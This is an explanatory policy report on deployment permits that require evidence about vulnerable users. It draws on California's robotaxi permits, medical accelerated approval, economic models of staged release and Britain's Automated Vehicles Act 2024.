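# Deployment permits that require evidence about effects on vulnerable users

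## What an evidence-conditioned permit is

Waymo carries paying passengers in driverless cars in California under a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger transport in the state. The CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) requires Waymo, as a condition of the permit, to report every quarter on, among other things, the availability and number of rides that disabled people can use.

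An evidence-conditioned permit is a conditional permit that requires its holder, the company or body operating under it, to produce specified evidence while it operates. This requirement is called an evidence condition. The regulator can limit or end the permit in light of the evidence. Regulators use such permits when a product seems useful enough to allow but some of its effects will appear only in use. This report covers effects on vulnerable users, meaning people whom a product is more likely to harm or serve badly because of their age, disability, pregnancy, illness or dependence.

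Medicine had such permits before transport did. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval, which let a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early signs of benefit if it then tested whether the benefit was real. The European Union added a similar route, conditional marketing authorisation, in 2006. In transport, the CPUC opened two pilot programmes for self-driving passenger services in 2018 and authorised fares in 2020. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every holder of its new permit to publish reports on how it meets the needs of older or disabled passengers. That scheme opened on 15 May 2026, but Popa reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) that by early September no operator in London had completed even the first stage of an application.

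### The six parts of a conditional permit

Any such permit has six parts, and California's robotaxi permit shows what each looks like in practice.

1. Who needs the permit. In California it is any company that carries members of the public in autonomous vehicles. The company must first hold a separate permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether the cars may use the roads at all.
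2. Which users the evidence must cover. The CPUC had in mind people who need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle, blind people, people with other disabilities, and people without the internet or a smartphone.
3. What question the evidence must answer. "Do wheelchair users wait longer for a ride than other passengers?" is a question that data could settle either way. The CPUC set a goal instead, to expand the benefits of the technology to all communities, including people with disabilities.
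4. By when. Each Californian report covers three months and falls due about a month later, according to the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*. A permit that requires a single large study needs a finishing date, and usually some dates along the way.
5. What the public gets to see. CPUC staff post the reports online, though companies may claim confidentiality for parts of them.
6. What follows if the evidence is late or bad. The range runs from a reminder, through fines and narrower permission, to withdrawal, the ending of the permit by the regulator or at the holder's request.

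Regulators can expand a company's permission to operate as well as restrict it. In August 2026 the CPUC let Waymo expand in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego, according to Sinkewicz's *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (2026). Three months later the DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents, according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV was acting under a different permit and responding to incidents on the road, so its ban doesn't show whether a company would ever face consequences for poor figures on accessible rides.

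The weak point of the Californian design is that it doesn't say what question the evidence must answer. The CPUC declined to define "accessibility" in order to keep the idea broad. It also judged that it was too early to set uniform targets for its related goal of serving poorer neighbourhoods, since companies would work at different scales and under different business models. That is reasonable for a new industry, but it means a company can file every report on time for years without anyone being able to say whether it has passed or failed.

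Late results and unfavorable results also need separate treatment, because a permit holder can usually control lateness but may get an unfavorable result from an honest, well-run study. If an unfavorable result ends the permit and a missing one brings only a letter, a holder who expects bad news is better off never finishing the study. Accelerated approval in medicine gives some reason to worry about this. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Accelerated approval* that a major criticism of the process has been that companies often complete the required studies late and sometimes not at all.

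### How it differs from other regulatory tools

Under full approval before sale, the regulator judges the evidence before the public gets the product. A conditional permit splits that judgment into a first decision based on less evidence and a second once evidence from use has come in. In the draft guidance that Al-Faruque described, the FDA noted that accelerated approvals generally rest on smaller or shorter trials, which may reveal less about rare or delayed harms. However, more testing before sale does not find every harm. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, argued that nobody can reliably anticipate many of the harms from AI systems before release, because a system's performance may change when people use it in new settings or connect it to other tools.

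Under incident reporting, a company reports a collision, an assault or a complaint after it happens, and the regulator looks for patterns. This catches dramatic failures but misses quiet ones, such as a wheelchair user waiting an hour and going home, which does not count as an incident. Until the CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), California's robotaxi companies reported incidents as quarterly totals, separately from their trip records, so staff could not readily see the times of day or places in which incidents clustered. The decision required a record of each incident, with its time and location, and included accessibility among the types of complaint. Such reports can form part of an evidence condition, but on their own they do not address a question that the regulator set beforehand.

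With voluntary transparency reports, unlike permits, the company chooses what to measure and when to publish, and can stop if the figures become embarrassing. In June 2024, companies reported AI incidents only through voluntary programmes, which Stein and Dunlop judged at the time to be less comprehensive than the compulsory schemes in other industries.

Contractual limits on how customers may use software are an even weaker source of knowledge. A vendor's terms may forbid use by children or for medical advice. These terms bind the customer but don't require the vendor to find out how many children use the product anyway. They may even discourage the vendor from checking, since a count of forbidden users would embarrass it.

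These categories blur in practice. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues sort American proposals for regulating AI into disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and stress how malleable those labels are. A conditional permit is a licence that includes a disclosure duty and may also require an outside audit, so it inherits the difficulties of each. Guha and colleagues warn that disclosure rules may require information that companies cannot collect. This is a serious problem for permits that require evidence about vulnerable users, since a taxi company, for example, does not ordinarily know which of its passengers are deaf, pregnant or ill.

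### Four terms from the study of effects

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters to the person. Cancer researchers, for example, may record whether a tumour shrinks, which they can see within months, instead of whether the patient lives longer. A teacher who counts the books pupils borrow to judge whether their reading is improving also uses a surrogate, and will be misled if the pupils don't read the books. Robotaxi reports use surrogates too. When the British government asked what permit holders should publish, one local authority proposed the success rate of automated ramps, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026). Reliable ramps are useful, but their success rate does not establish that wheelchair users get where they want to go.

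A confirmatory study is a study done after approval to test whether the expected benefit is real. Someone who buys a mattress after lying on it for ten minutes in a shop, then records how they sleep during the hundred-day return period, is running a small one. The return period is essential because it lets the buyer act on a disappointing result. According to Al-Faruque, about two dozen accelerated approvals in cancer medicine ended in recent years after the drugs failed to show their expected benefit.

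The comparator is the group or situation without the product against which researchers judge its effect. Someone who takes a cold remedy and feels well after a week learns little about whether it worked unless they know how long untreated colds last. The choice of comparator can reverse the conclusion. Suppose wheelchair users wait 20 minutes for a robotaxi, other passengers wait 6 minutes, and an accessible taxi with a human driver takes 45 minutes to arrive. The robotaxi service treats wheelchair users badly compared with other passengers, but it is a large improvement on what they had before. Both findings are true, so if a permit doesn't name the comparator, the holder can choose the more flattering one.

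The denominator is the number of people, trips or conversations among which harmful events are counted. Three complaints of food poisoning are more worrying at a café that served 50 people than at a canteen that served 5,000. In California the denominator has grown quickly. According to the CPUC, driverless passenger services there averaged under 10,000 miles per three-month period before December 2022 and covered over two million in the period that ended in May 2024. Ten collisions would be one per 1,000 miles if the services had driven 10,000 miles, but one per 200,000 if they had driven two million, and the count alone would not show that difference.

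Some failure rates use a denominator that excludes the people they are meant to cover. For example, a company that counts failures only among completed rides omits everyone it turned away. The CPUC's reporting rules for pilot services address this by requiring companies to report how many wheelchair-accessible rides passengers requested, how many were fulfilled, how many failed because no accessible vehicle was free, and how many the vehicle's operator refused. These figures still omit people who no longer request rides because they have learned not to expect one.

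### Why vulnerable users need evidence of their own

Trials before launch often leave out the people most at risk. Drug companies have commonly kept pregnant women and children out of early trials, to protect them, and then sold the drug to a public that includes both. California has done something similar with robotaxis. In 2020 the CPUC kept its ban on carrying unaccompanied minors, and its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal one commissioner put forward in September, left the rules for carrying them to a later decision. The ban is easy to defend, but it also means that lawful service produces no record of how children cope alone in a driverless car, which is what the CPUC would most want to know before lifting it.

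Where vulnerable people do take part in a trial, there are usually too few of them to measure their risk well. Suppose a company tries its product on 3,000 people, 30 of them pregnant, and nobody is harmed. A rate of harm much above one in a thousand is then unlikely for the group as a whole, but the rate among pregnant users could be far higher. Even if it were 9.5 per cent, a group of 30 would escape harm about one time in twenty (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the trial can't rule out harm to almost one pregnant user in ten.

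Averages then hide what the data do contain. Imagine a taxi service in which one ride request in a hundred comes from a wheelchair user, 40 per cent of those requests fail, and 2 per cent of all others do. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 40 + 0.99 × 2, or 2.38 per cent, which is much like a good service's rate. Worse, if wheelchair users lose patience and make half as many requests, the overall rate falls to about 2.19 per cent, so the service appears to improve because the people it fails most often are using it less.

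Evidence from the first year of a service may also come from a product that nobody has yet adapted for disabled people. *Impact of Automation on Disabled People Summary Report*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, says that developers typically make the technology work safely before they turn to the passenger's experience, so accessibility can fall into the background. The people TRL consulted also doubted that any single solution would suit passengers whose needs differ so much. Average results for disabled passengers can therefore hide bad results for wheelchair users behind good ones for blind passengers.

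Who counts as vulnerable depends on the product. The CPUC's list includes people without smartphones because they may be unable to book a robotaxi, though a healthy person without a smartphone has no special reason to fear a new medicine. Regulators disagree about whether to name vulnerable groups at all, and some have been inconsistent. San Francisco's transport agencies and the Greenlining Institute, an advocacy group, wanted robotaxi safety plans to address people especially exposed to harassment, including women, immigrants and people of colour. The CPUC chose a general goal of protecting passenger safety, on the ground that it protects all customers "without preference or exception", while accepting that certain groups need procedures fitted to them. That goal is unobjectionable as a statement of whom the law protects, but it falls short as an evidence condition because permit holders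 can report on all passengers together without reporting separately on any group.

Vulnerability can also be temporary. In the British consultation, a respondent from the emergency services listed intoxicated passengers alongside children and disabled people as those whom someone should watch over. Vulnerability may last a lifetime, as with some disabilities, months, as with pregnancy, or hours, as with drunkenness. A lasting condition is comparatively easy to study, since a willing passenger can state it once, when opening an account, and the company can then follow that person's trips. But a user who was well when opening an account may later become suicidal within days. To count such people, a company must ask at the time, infer their state from what they do, or contact a sample of users afterwards. Each method intrudes on people at a bad moment. Stein and Dunlop, who favour closer monitoring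 of AI products, warned that government scanning of people's conversations with chatbots would limit political freedom. An evidence condition that covers temporary vulnerability therefore has to state how the permit holder may look for it, as well as what the holder must find out.

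## Deciding whether to allow operation before the evidence exists

A regulator that lacks evidence about a product's effects on vulnerable users must still decide whether a company can sell it. The regulator can refuse until the evidence exists, allow the product without conditions, or issue a conditional permit. It risks delaying a product that would help people or allowing one that would harm them. The choice depends on how likely each outcome is and on how likely the regulator is to get the evidence it asks for.

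### An example with numbers

Suppose a product will be on sale for at most ten years. The regulator thinks there is a 0.7 chance that it is good and brings the public 10 units of benefit a year, and a 0.3 chance that it is bad and does 20 units of harm a year. The units could be money or health, and every year counts equally.

If the regulator allows the product freely, an average year is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and ten years are worth 10. The total is low because nobody checks the product, so a bad one stays on sale for all ten years.

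If the regulator waits two years for a perfect study, the public gets no benefit during that time. A good product then has eight years on sale and a bad one never goes on sale, so the expected benefit of waiting is 0.7 × 8 × 10 = 56.

Under a conditional permit, the company sells the product immediately while a two-year study runs. The first two years are worth 2 × 1 = 2. Let q be the chance that someone finishes the study and the regulator acts on it. If that happens, the remaining eight years are worth 56, the same as after waiting. If not, the product stays on sale unchecked and those years are worth 8 × 1 = 8. The expected total is 2 + 56q + 8(1 − q), or 10 + 48q.

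The permit beats waiting if 10 + 48q is more than 56, which requires q to exceed 46/48, or about 0.96. This threshold is high because selling two years early gains only 2 units on average, while failing to finish the study or act on it loses 48. If the study would instead take four years without sales, waiting is worth 0.7 × 6 × 10 = 42, and the threshold for q falls to 32/48, or about 0.67. The regulator needs to know how much longer it would take to learn the answer without selling the product, and how often permit holders and regulators carry out conditions like these. Medicine's history of late and missing studies is a reason not to assume that q is near 0.96.

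An overall completion rate can also mislead, because all of the 48 comes from stopping bad products (0.3 × 8 × 20 = 48). Finishing the study of a good product changes nothing, since that product would have stayed on sale anyway. So q should be the completion rate for bad products alone. Suppose holders finish 90 per cent of the studies of good products but only half of the studies of bad ones, because they suspect the results will be unfavourable. The overall rate is then 0.78, which is above 0.67, but the permit is worth only 10 + 48 × 0.5 = 34, compared with 42 for waiting four years.

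### Lasting harm and imperfect studies

The calculation so far assumes that withdrawing a bad product ends the harm. If two years of selling it also causes a lasting loss, L, perhaps because children who used it fell behind at school and never caught up, the permit's value falls by 0.3L. Even if q is 1, the permit is then worth 58 − 0.3L, so waiting two years is better once L passes about 6.7, which is a third of the harm the bad product does in a year. If evidence before launch takes four years, waiting is better only once L passes about 53.

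Economists call the value of keeping such a decision open quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that someone could clear for farming. Clearing is irreversible, but keeping the forest for now leaves both choices open while people learn what it contains. In the OECD's figures, clearing the forest later is worth 140, while keeping it is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not. Someone who waits can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second. The gain depends on a real prospect of learning, so a regulator that refuses a product while nobody studies it gains nothing from the delay. Waiting can also do irreversible damage, as the OECD points out for global warming, which continues while governments study it.

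Some releases cannot be undone. If anyone can download a program and keep running it, people may go on using it after the regulator withdraws permission. Acting on the study then changes nothing, so the permit is worth 10, the same as free permission.

An imperfect study lowers the value of both waiting and the permit. If the study is right nine times in ten, waiting two years is worth 8 × (0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 20) = 45.6, because the regulator now rejects some good products and admits some bad ones. The permit is then worth 10 + 37.6q, and the threshold barely moves, to about 0.95. A difference in quality between the two studies matters much more. If the study before launch is right nine times in ten and the study in use is perfect, the threshold falls to about 0.74. If instead the study before launch is perfect and the study in use is right nine times in ten, the permit is worth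 at most 47.6, which is less than the 56 from waiting.

Studying a product in use could produce better or worse evidence about vulnerable users than a trial before launch. Trials before launch often leave these users out, but the permit holder may change the product while a study in use is running. A chatbot company may replace the underlying model several times in two years, and the results would then describe a product that nobody uses any more.

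### Whether anyone can learn without releasing the product

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents a two-period model in which people discover harm only by using the technology. Each unit of use brings a benefit, but a harmful technology also does damage that exceeds the benefit. The chance of discovering harm equals adoption as a fraction of full adoption, so a full release reveals whether the technology is harmful by the end of the first period.

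Gans found that if society can reverse adoption, a full release can be right even when the planner expects a loss at first. With the yearly figures from the example and two periods of equal weight, a period of sales produces an average loss once the chance that the product is bad exceeds one in three, but releasing it is still worthwhile up to a chance of one in two. At one in two, the average loss of 5 in the first period equals the average gain of 5 in the second, when only a good product stays on sale. If adoption is irreversible, a planner who expects a net benefit should release more slowly than one who cannot learn, while one who expects a net loss may still want to learn from a small release.

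Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reached a more cautious conclusion. In their model, it is best to adopt a technology slowly at first and faster later. Gans traced the difference to their assumption that people learn about the risks over time whether or not anyone uses the technology, so there is no reason to release it in order to learn.

Neither assumption fits vulnerable users well. Knowledge about them doesn't accumulate over time if trials leave them out, and use of a product doesn't reliably reveal harm to them. Gans treats a period without signs of harm as good news, which is sensible for a product that might catch fire but much less so for one that might make lonely people lonelier. Averages can hide harm to a small group even if the whole population adopts the product. An evidence condition is meant to make Gans's assumption true by requiring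 someone to look for such harm.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) contains the closest economic model of a conditional permit. In the model, the developer is more optimistic than society about the harm its system may do, and the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs. The chance that a limited release produces information rises with the number of users until it reaches certainty. A tax on actual harm deters an optimistic developer too little, because the developer doesn't expect to pay it. A tax adjusted to the developer's own beliefs gives it a reason to feign pessimism, because a pessimist would pay less. The best outcome in the model comes from capping the number of users in the first period, then approving or withdrawing the system in the second. If the release is irreversible, the regulator should allow only products whose expected benefits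 already exceed their expected harms.

A cap is particularly useful against lasting harm. In the example, limiting the product to a tenth of users for the first two years reduces the gain from early sales from 2 to 0.2, but it also reduces the lasting loss to a tenth. If the study is certain to succeed, the capped permit is better than a four-year wait as long as L, measured at full scale, is below about 470, compared with 53 without the cap.

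Guerreiro and colleagues assume, however, that every household is the same, so any tenth of users makes a good sample. A tenth of a taxi service's real customers may include too few wheelchair users. They also assume that the regulator acts on whatever it learns, so their result doesn't account for failure to enforce. In one extension relevant to vulnerable users, people overlook harm to themselves, for instance because they lack self-control, and pay full price for a product that is bad for them. The developer then loses no sales by harming its customers, which strengthens the case for regulation.

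### Who pays for the evidence

A regulator usually wants more evidence than a company wants to pay for. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, modelled a firm that pays for research and profits from approval whether the product is good or bad. The regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both see every result, and approval is final. If the regulator cannot commit to a standard beforehand, it sets a high one, because it does not pay for the research. The firm foresees this and gives up research early. If the regulator commits at the outset to a more lenient standard, the firm continues its research longer after discouraging results, and both are better off.

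This is a reason to state before launch what result will satisfy an evidence condition. It is also a reason to consider what the study will cost, because a regulator that demands a very large study of pregnant users may get no study, and companies may exclude pregnant women from the product.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, added the possibility of withdrawal. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare starts with some confidence that the product is good and revises it as results come in. Before launch, the planner abandons the product if confidence falls too low and launches it if confidence rises high enough. After launch, the planner withdraws the product if confidence falls below a level between those two. A product already on sale may stay there on evidence that would not have been enough to launch it, because research before launch costs money,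 while learning after launch has no direct cost in the model.

In this model, a firm left to itself launches its product at once and never withdraws it. The best way to restrain the firm depends on how much a good product benefits other people. When that benefit is large, as Henry and colleagues judge it to be for many drugs, the main danger is too little research. The regulator should set lenient standards for both approval and withdrawal, and the law should shield the firm from claims for damages. When the benefit to others is small, the threat of damages is useful because it discourages the firm from pursuing poor prospects.

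This supports early permission, but only if information keeps arriving after launch, everyone can see it, and the regulator has committed itself to withdrawing the product at a stated point. A real regulator has to secure these three conditions through the permit. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that drugs are difficult to monitor after approval, which can prevent timely withdrawal. They also cite aircraft certification as an example of lenient regulation backed by liability, but the fact that regulators are lenient in an industry is not evidence that they should be. Boeing's 737 MAX received its certificate 394 days after its first flight, and two of the aircraft later crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

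Their basic model also assumes that a product can be withdrawn without loss, which is unrealistic when people come to depend on it. A disabled passenger who sells an adapted car because a robotaxi service has arrived is worse off than before if the service then closes. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, studied activities that are costly to undo, such as company mergers, and worked out when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. A regulator that issues a conditional permit can't make that promise, but it could require the holder to plan for the people who would lose the service.

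### Adaptive licensing of medicines

Medicine already had a detailed design for staged permission. Eichler, Oye and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive licensing*, objected that a traditional licence changes a drug's status from experimental to supposedly proven at a single moment. They proposed repeated rounds in which companies gather data and regulators review it. Eichler, Baird and colleagues (2015), in *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways*, described the steps. The company first seeks a licence for a limited group of patients, typically those with a serious unmet need, often based on smaller trials. It agrees with the regulator beforehand what further evidence it will gather and by when. Controls on prescribing keep the drug to the licensed group, which the regulator widens or narrows as results arrive. The regulator must also have the power and political will to withdraw the drug.

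Their case for early access concerns people who will otherwise miss their chance at treatment. Every patient has a period in which a treatment could help, and it ends with death or damage that no drug can repair. If the number of new cases each year is steady, a year's delay excludes one year's worth of patients, whether the disease takes months or decades to run its course. Waiting therefore does irreversible harm to people with slow diseases as surely as to people with fast ones.

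Eichler and colleagues held that a drug's expected benefits must outweigh its expected risks for the people who receive it, and that regulators should relax only how certain they need to be. Gans's model is more permissive, since it can support releasing a product that will probably hurt its first users because later users will gain from what is learned. Whether that is fair is an ethical question, and a more serious one when the first users are children or ill people.

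Bodies that assess the value of treatments worried that adaptive licensing would mean abandoning a tried route to market, and insurers were wary of paying high prices for drugs with less evidence behind them. Others thought the existing rules were flexible enough. According to *Enhancing translational research impact through collaborative process innovation*, the idea led to a pilot by the European Medicines Agency, under the new name of adaptive pathways. When Eichler and colleagues wrote in 2015, the expected reduction in overall harm to patients was still a forecast, and it depended on regulators and companies carrying out the later steps.

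Adaptive licensing starts with the patients in greatest need, so very ill people get the drug first and provide the first evidence. This feature transfers badly to consumer products, because a company launching a chatbot or a taxi service would more naturally start with the people least likely to come to harm. Starting with them is prudent, but every stage of the release could then pass without any evidence about vulnerable users, unless the permit specifies when and how to include them.

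### The argument over licensing AI

In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), Malgieri and Pasquale proposed that the law should presume high-risk AI unlawful until its developer shows that it is not unfair, discriminatory or inaccurate. They developed the idea further in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023). In the example, they would have the regulator wait until the developer supplies the evidence. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who can best reduce it and who profits from the sale. They conceded that such a rule might look unworkable when firms of every size already used AI, and suggested starting with the most troubling practices of the largest firms.

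The presumption against operation works best for faults that a developer can find before release, such as a speech system that misunderstands people with a stammer. It works less well for harms that depend on months of use, because the developer can't gather the evidence needed to rebut it without operating the system. A regulator could require justification beforehand for whatever the developer can test. For the rest, it could allow operation on condition that the developer gathers evidence.

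Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), examined approval regulation, in which a government grants a licence based on experiments it has required. They thought a simple copy of drug regulation would fit the most advanced AI models poorly. A drug is a fixed substance, but developers keep modifying a model and other companies build on it, so it is hard to say what the product is. Regulators may also be unable to sensibly estimate the probability of some harms. This affects the example, whose answers depend on the 0.7 chance that the product is good. If the true chance were 0.9, free permission would be worth 70 and waiting two years 72, so the two options would be almost equally good.

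*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and urges governments to seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. It recommends several steps that regulators should take before applying it. It also notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Because those devices have defined medical purposes, they show that a regulator can license AI for a particular use, but not whether one could license a general model.

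Guha and colleagues doubt that governments are ready for licensing. An agency needs standards for judging applicants and staff who can apply them, and both are scarce for AI. The expense of a licence can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. An evidence condition could make this worse, since a study large enough to cover a small group of vulnerable users costs a start-up about as much as it costs a large company. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest starting with the largest firms, which would help, though a small company's chatbot can harm a suicidal user just as badly.

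The dispute about licences stems from a disagreement over how much evidence should come before regulation. Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), argued that policy should both rest on scientific evidence and help to produce it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), agreed that evidence is indispensable but warned that a high standard of proof for regulation leads governments to neglect some risks. They pointed out that calls for more evidence helped to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. They wanted AI regulation to aim first at finding and studying risks, and set out 15 goals for doing so.

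The two groups are closer than their labels suggest, since both want governments to make companies produce evidence. They differ in emphasis over what to do until that evidence exists, and a conditional permit does not settle this because it lets the company operate in the meantime. The tobacco precedent applies to permits too, because a company that can keep selling until its study is finished has a strong incentive to call for more research. In the example, such a permit, with q at zero, is worth 10, the same as having no condition.

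## Writing the duty into the permit, as Britain did for self-driving passenger services

A permit produces evidence only if its terms oblige someone to produce it. Under Part 5 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the regulator must consider, before granting a permit, how far it is likely to improve understanding of how to design and run services for older and disabled passengers. Every permit must also oblige its holder to publish reports on what it does for these passengers. But the Act doesn't require the regulator to ensure that a permit improves this understanding, or the company to report the results of its efforts.

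### How Part 5 works

Section 82 lets the government permit a company to carry passengers in a vehicle that drives itself, or in one the company is testing to develop such a vehicle. In England the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) grants the permits on behalf of the Secretary of State for Transport. Each permit must specify where the service can run, in which vehicles, for how long and on what conditions. A condition can limit the service, for instance to certain hours, or require the holder to do something, such as publish reports.

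The permit appeals to companies because section 83 exempts the service from the ordinary law on taxis, buses and private hire vehicles (cars that passengers book in advance). But a taxi-like service needs the consent of every local taxi licensing authority in its area, which in London is Transport for London (TfL). An authority that fails to answer within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, counts as having consented. The regulator must also consult the traffic authorities and emergency services that the permit would substantially affect. Part 5 does not require it to consult older or disabled people, although the government's guidance for applicants, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), encourages companies to talk to them.

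Section 88 allows permit conditions about collecting information and sharing it with public bodies or with private businesses such as insurers. Anyone who receives information under such a condition commits an offence by passing it on or using it for another purpose, unless the law allows it or the company has consented. This reassures companies that hand over sensitive data, but it also means that a regulator with good figures on disabled passengers can't simply publish them.

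Section 89 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* leaves regulations to set out when the regulator can change, suspend or withdraw a permit. Breaking an obligation in a permit is an infringement under section 84, and Schedule 6 provides the sanctions, including a penalty that can grow each day until the failure ends. A daily penalty suits an overdue report because the company can stop the penalty growing by publishing the report.

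DVSA can't use these sanctions yet. Part 5 came into force on 15 May 2026 without section 84, according to *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of technology laws. The Department for Transport plans to introduce monetary penalties when it implements the whole Act, which it expects to do in the second half of 2027. Until then DVSA can suspend or withdraw the permit of a company that doesn't report, but can't fine it. One respondent to the government's consultation objected that fines would suit minor traffic infractions better than changes to a permit would. Fines would also suit late reports better, since a regulator is unlikely to shut down a taxi service because its annual report is six weeks late.

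### Learning as a factor, and reports on steps

Section 87(3) of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the regulator, DVSA, to "have regard to" the likely improvement in understanding of how to serve disabled passengers. In English law, this phrase means a decision-maker must consider something but can generally decide how much weight to give it. DVSA could therefore grant a permit from which nobody would learn anything about disabled passengers, as long as it had considered the point. Nobody has to check afterwards whether understanding improved. But a stricter rule could block a four-vehicle shuttle in a small town, which may be worth having even if it carries too few disabled people for anyone to learn much.

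Section 87(3) could still be useful, because how much anyone learns from a service depends on the conditions in its permit. A permit that requires the company to record what happens to wheelchair users will improve understanding more than one that doesn't. A regulator that takes the section seriously has a reason to write a strong evidence condition, and can count a refusal to accept one against the applicant.

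Section 87(4) requires reports about the service and "in particular about the steps which it takes" to serve older or disabled people and to keep all passengers safe. Suppose a company trains 150 staff, adds spoken announcements to its cars and meets disability organisations four times a year, but 400 of the 1,000 ride requests it receives from wheelchair users that year fail. A report on the training, announcements and meetings would cover the required steps and could leave out the 400 failures. Another company might buy low-floor vehicles at the outset, serve wheelchair users well and have hardly any steps to report.

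There are still good reasons to ask a company what steps it has taken. It can describe them without asking passengers about their health. In safeguarding, the number of cases also means little unless the company explains how it looked for them. A professional body told the Department for Transport that taxi drivers often help to identify and disrupt exploitation, and a local authority asked how anyone would spot the signs in a driverless vehicle. If a driverless service records fewer cases of children travelling under duress, the reason may be that nobody was there to notice.

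A permit could impose a duty about outcomes instead of steps, but a duty to report an outcome is very different from a duty to achieve one.

| Wording of the duty | What the company must do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the steps taken to meet disabled passengers' needs | Describe its ramps, training and meetings | It can comply fully while the service is poor |
| Publish waiting times and failed requests for wheelchair users and for everyone else | Measure both groups in the same way | It may not know which passengers to count, and poor figures have no automatic consequence |
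| Ensure that wheelchair users wait no longer than everyone else | Achieve the result | It can make everyone wait longer, or refuse the wheelchair users who are hardest to reach |

An evidence condition usually works best if it requires the company to report outcomes, along with the steps it took, which help explain the figures. A company can comply with a reporting duty even when its results are bad, whereas a duty to achieve a particular result gives it a reason to hide failures. Targets may make sense later, once several companies have reported and the regulator knows what is achievable.

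Britain could adopt this wording without changing the Act. The words "in particular" make the steps the minimum that reports must cover, and the Department for Transport has confirmed that the reports aren't limited to them. DVSA could therefore use each permit to require reporting on waiting times and failed requests, though it could also require nothing beyond the minimum.

A permit condition could also deal with some smaller gaps. Part 5 doesn't define "older" or "disabled", so one company might count passengers over 60 and another those over 75. Section 87(4) refers to "passengers", whereas section 84 refers to a "passenger (or potential passenger)". Read literally, the reporting duty doesn't cover a blind person who gave up on the booking app. A court might read it more generously, but a condition could remove the doubt by covering everyone who tries to book.

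The reports also cover only the holder's automated services. A company that also runs human-driven cars could send one of those to every wheelchair user. This might be the best service available to them, but their trips would be missing from the report, and the automated service would appear to have had no trouble with wheelchair users. To prevent this, the condition could require the company to count requests before it decides which car to send.

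### What the regulations and guidance added

*The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* set out the procedure. The government consulted on a draft in 2025, and Lightwood's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament, mentions only one change, which allows more information to reach the emergency services. Under the draft, a permit can last up to five years. The Department for Transport chose that limit to match the licences of private hire operators, but it will grant the first permits for only about 12 to 18 months. In the consultation, 63 per cent of those who answered supported shorter permits at first. One wrote that long permits risk "entrenching flawed systems before their real-world impacts are fully understood".

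A short permit lets the regulator act early on the evidence, but only if the evidence arrives before the renewal decision. Holders must apply for renewal between six and two months before the permit expires. If a 12-month permit starts on 1 January 2027, the company must apply between July and October, but an annual report on 2027 can't appear before January 2028. DVSA could wait for the report, since the old permit stays valid while a decision is pending, but it doesn't have to. With an 18-month permit, the company would apply between January and April 2028, and DVSA could have the annual report when it decides. Quarterly reports, like those in California, would give DVSA evidence in time for permits of either length.

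The draft regulations let the Secretary of State withdraw a permit if the holder breaks a condition, or if the applicant made a "material statement of expectation" that has not come true. If an applicant states that a fifth of its fleet will carry wheelchair users within a year and this doesn't happen, DVSA can change, suspend or withdraw the permit, even though the Act itself sets no such target. A well-advised applicant will therefore promise as little as possible. DVSA could respond by asking every applicant for specific figures and treating a vague answer as a weakness in the application.

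If a company fails to publish information that its permit requires it to publish, the Secretary of State can release the information, but only if the company has already shared it with the government. This power is therefore useless when the company never collected the information. A permit condition could prevent this by requiring the company to collect named figures and send them to DVSA before the publication date.

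Most of what the public reports will contain is still undecided. The Department for Transport has suggested an annual report that lists safety incidents and complaints by category, along with the number of vehicles, miles and passenger journeys. It would not show how many journeys disabled passengers made, so readers could not work out how often those passengers had problems. For example, a report might show 12 complaints from wheelchair users and 200,000 journeys overall. That would be about one complaint for every 17 journeys by wheelchair users if they made 200 of the journeys, but about one for every 1,700 if they made 20,000.

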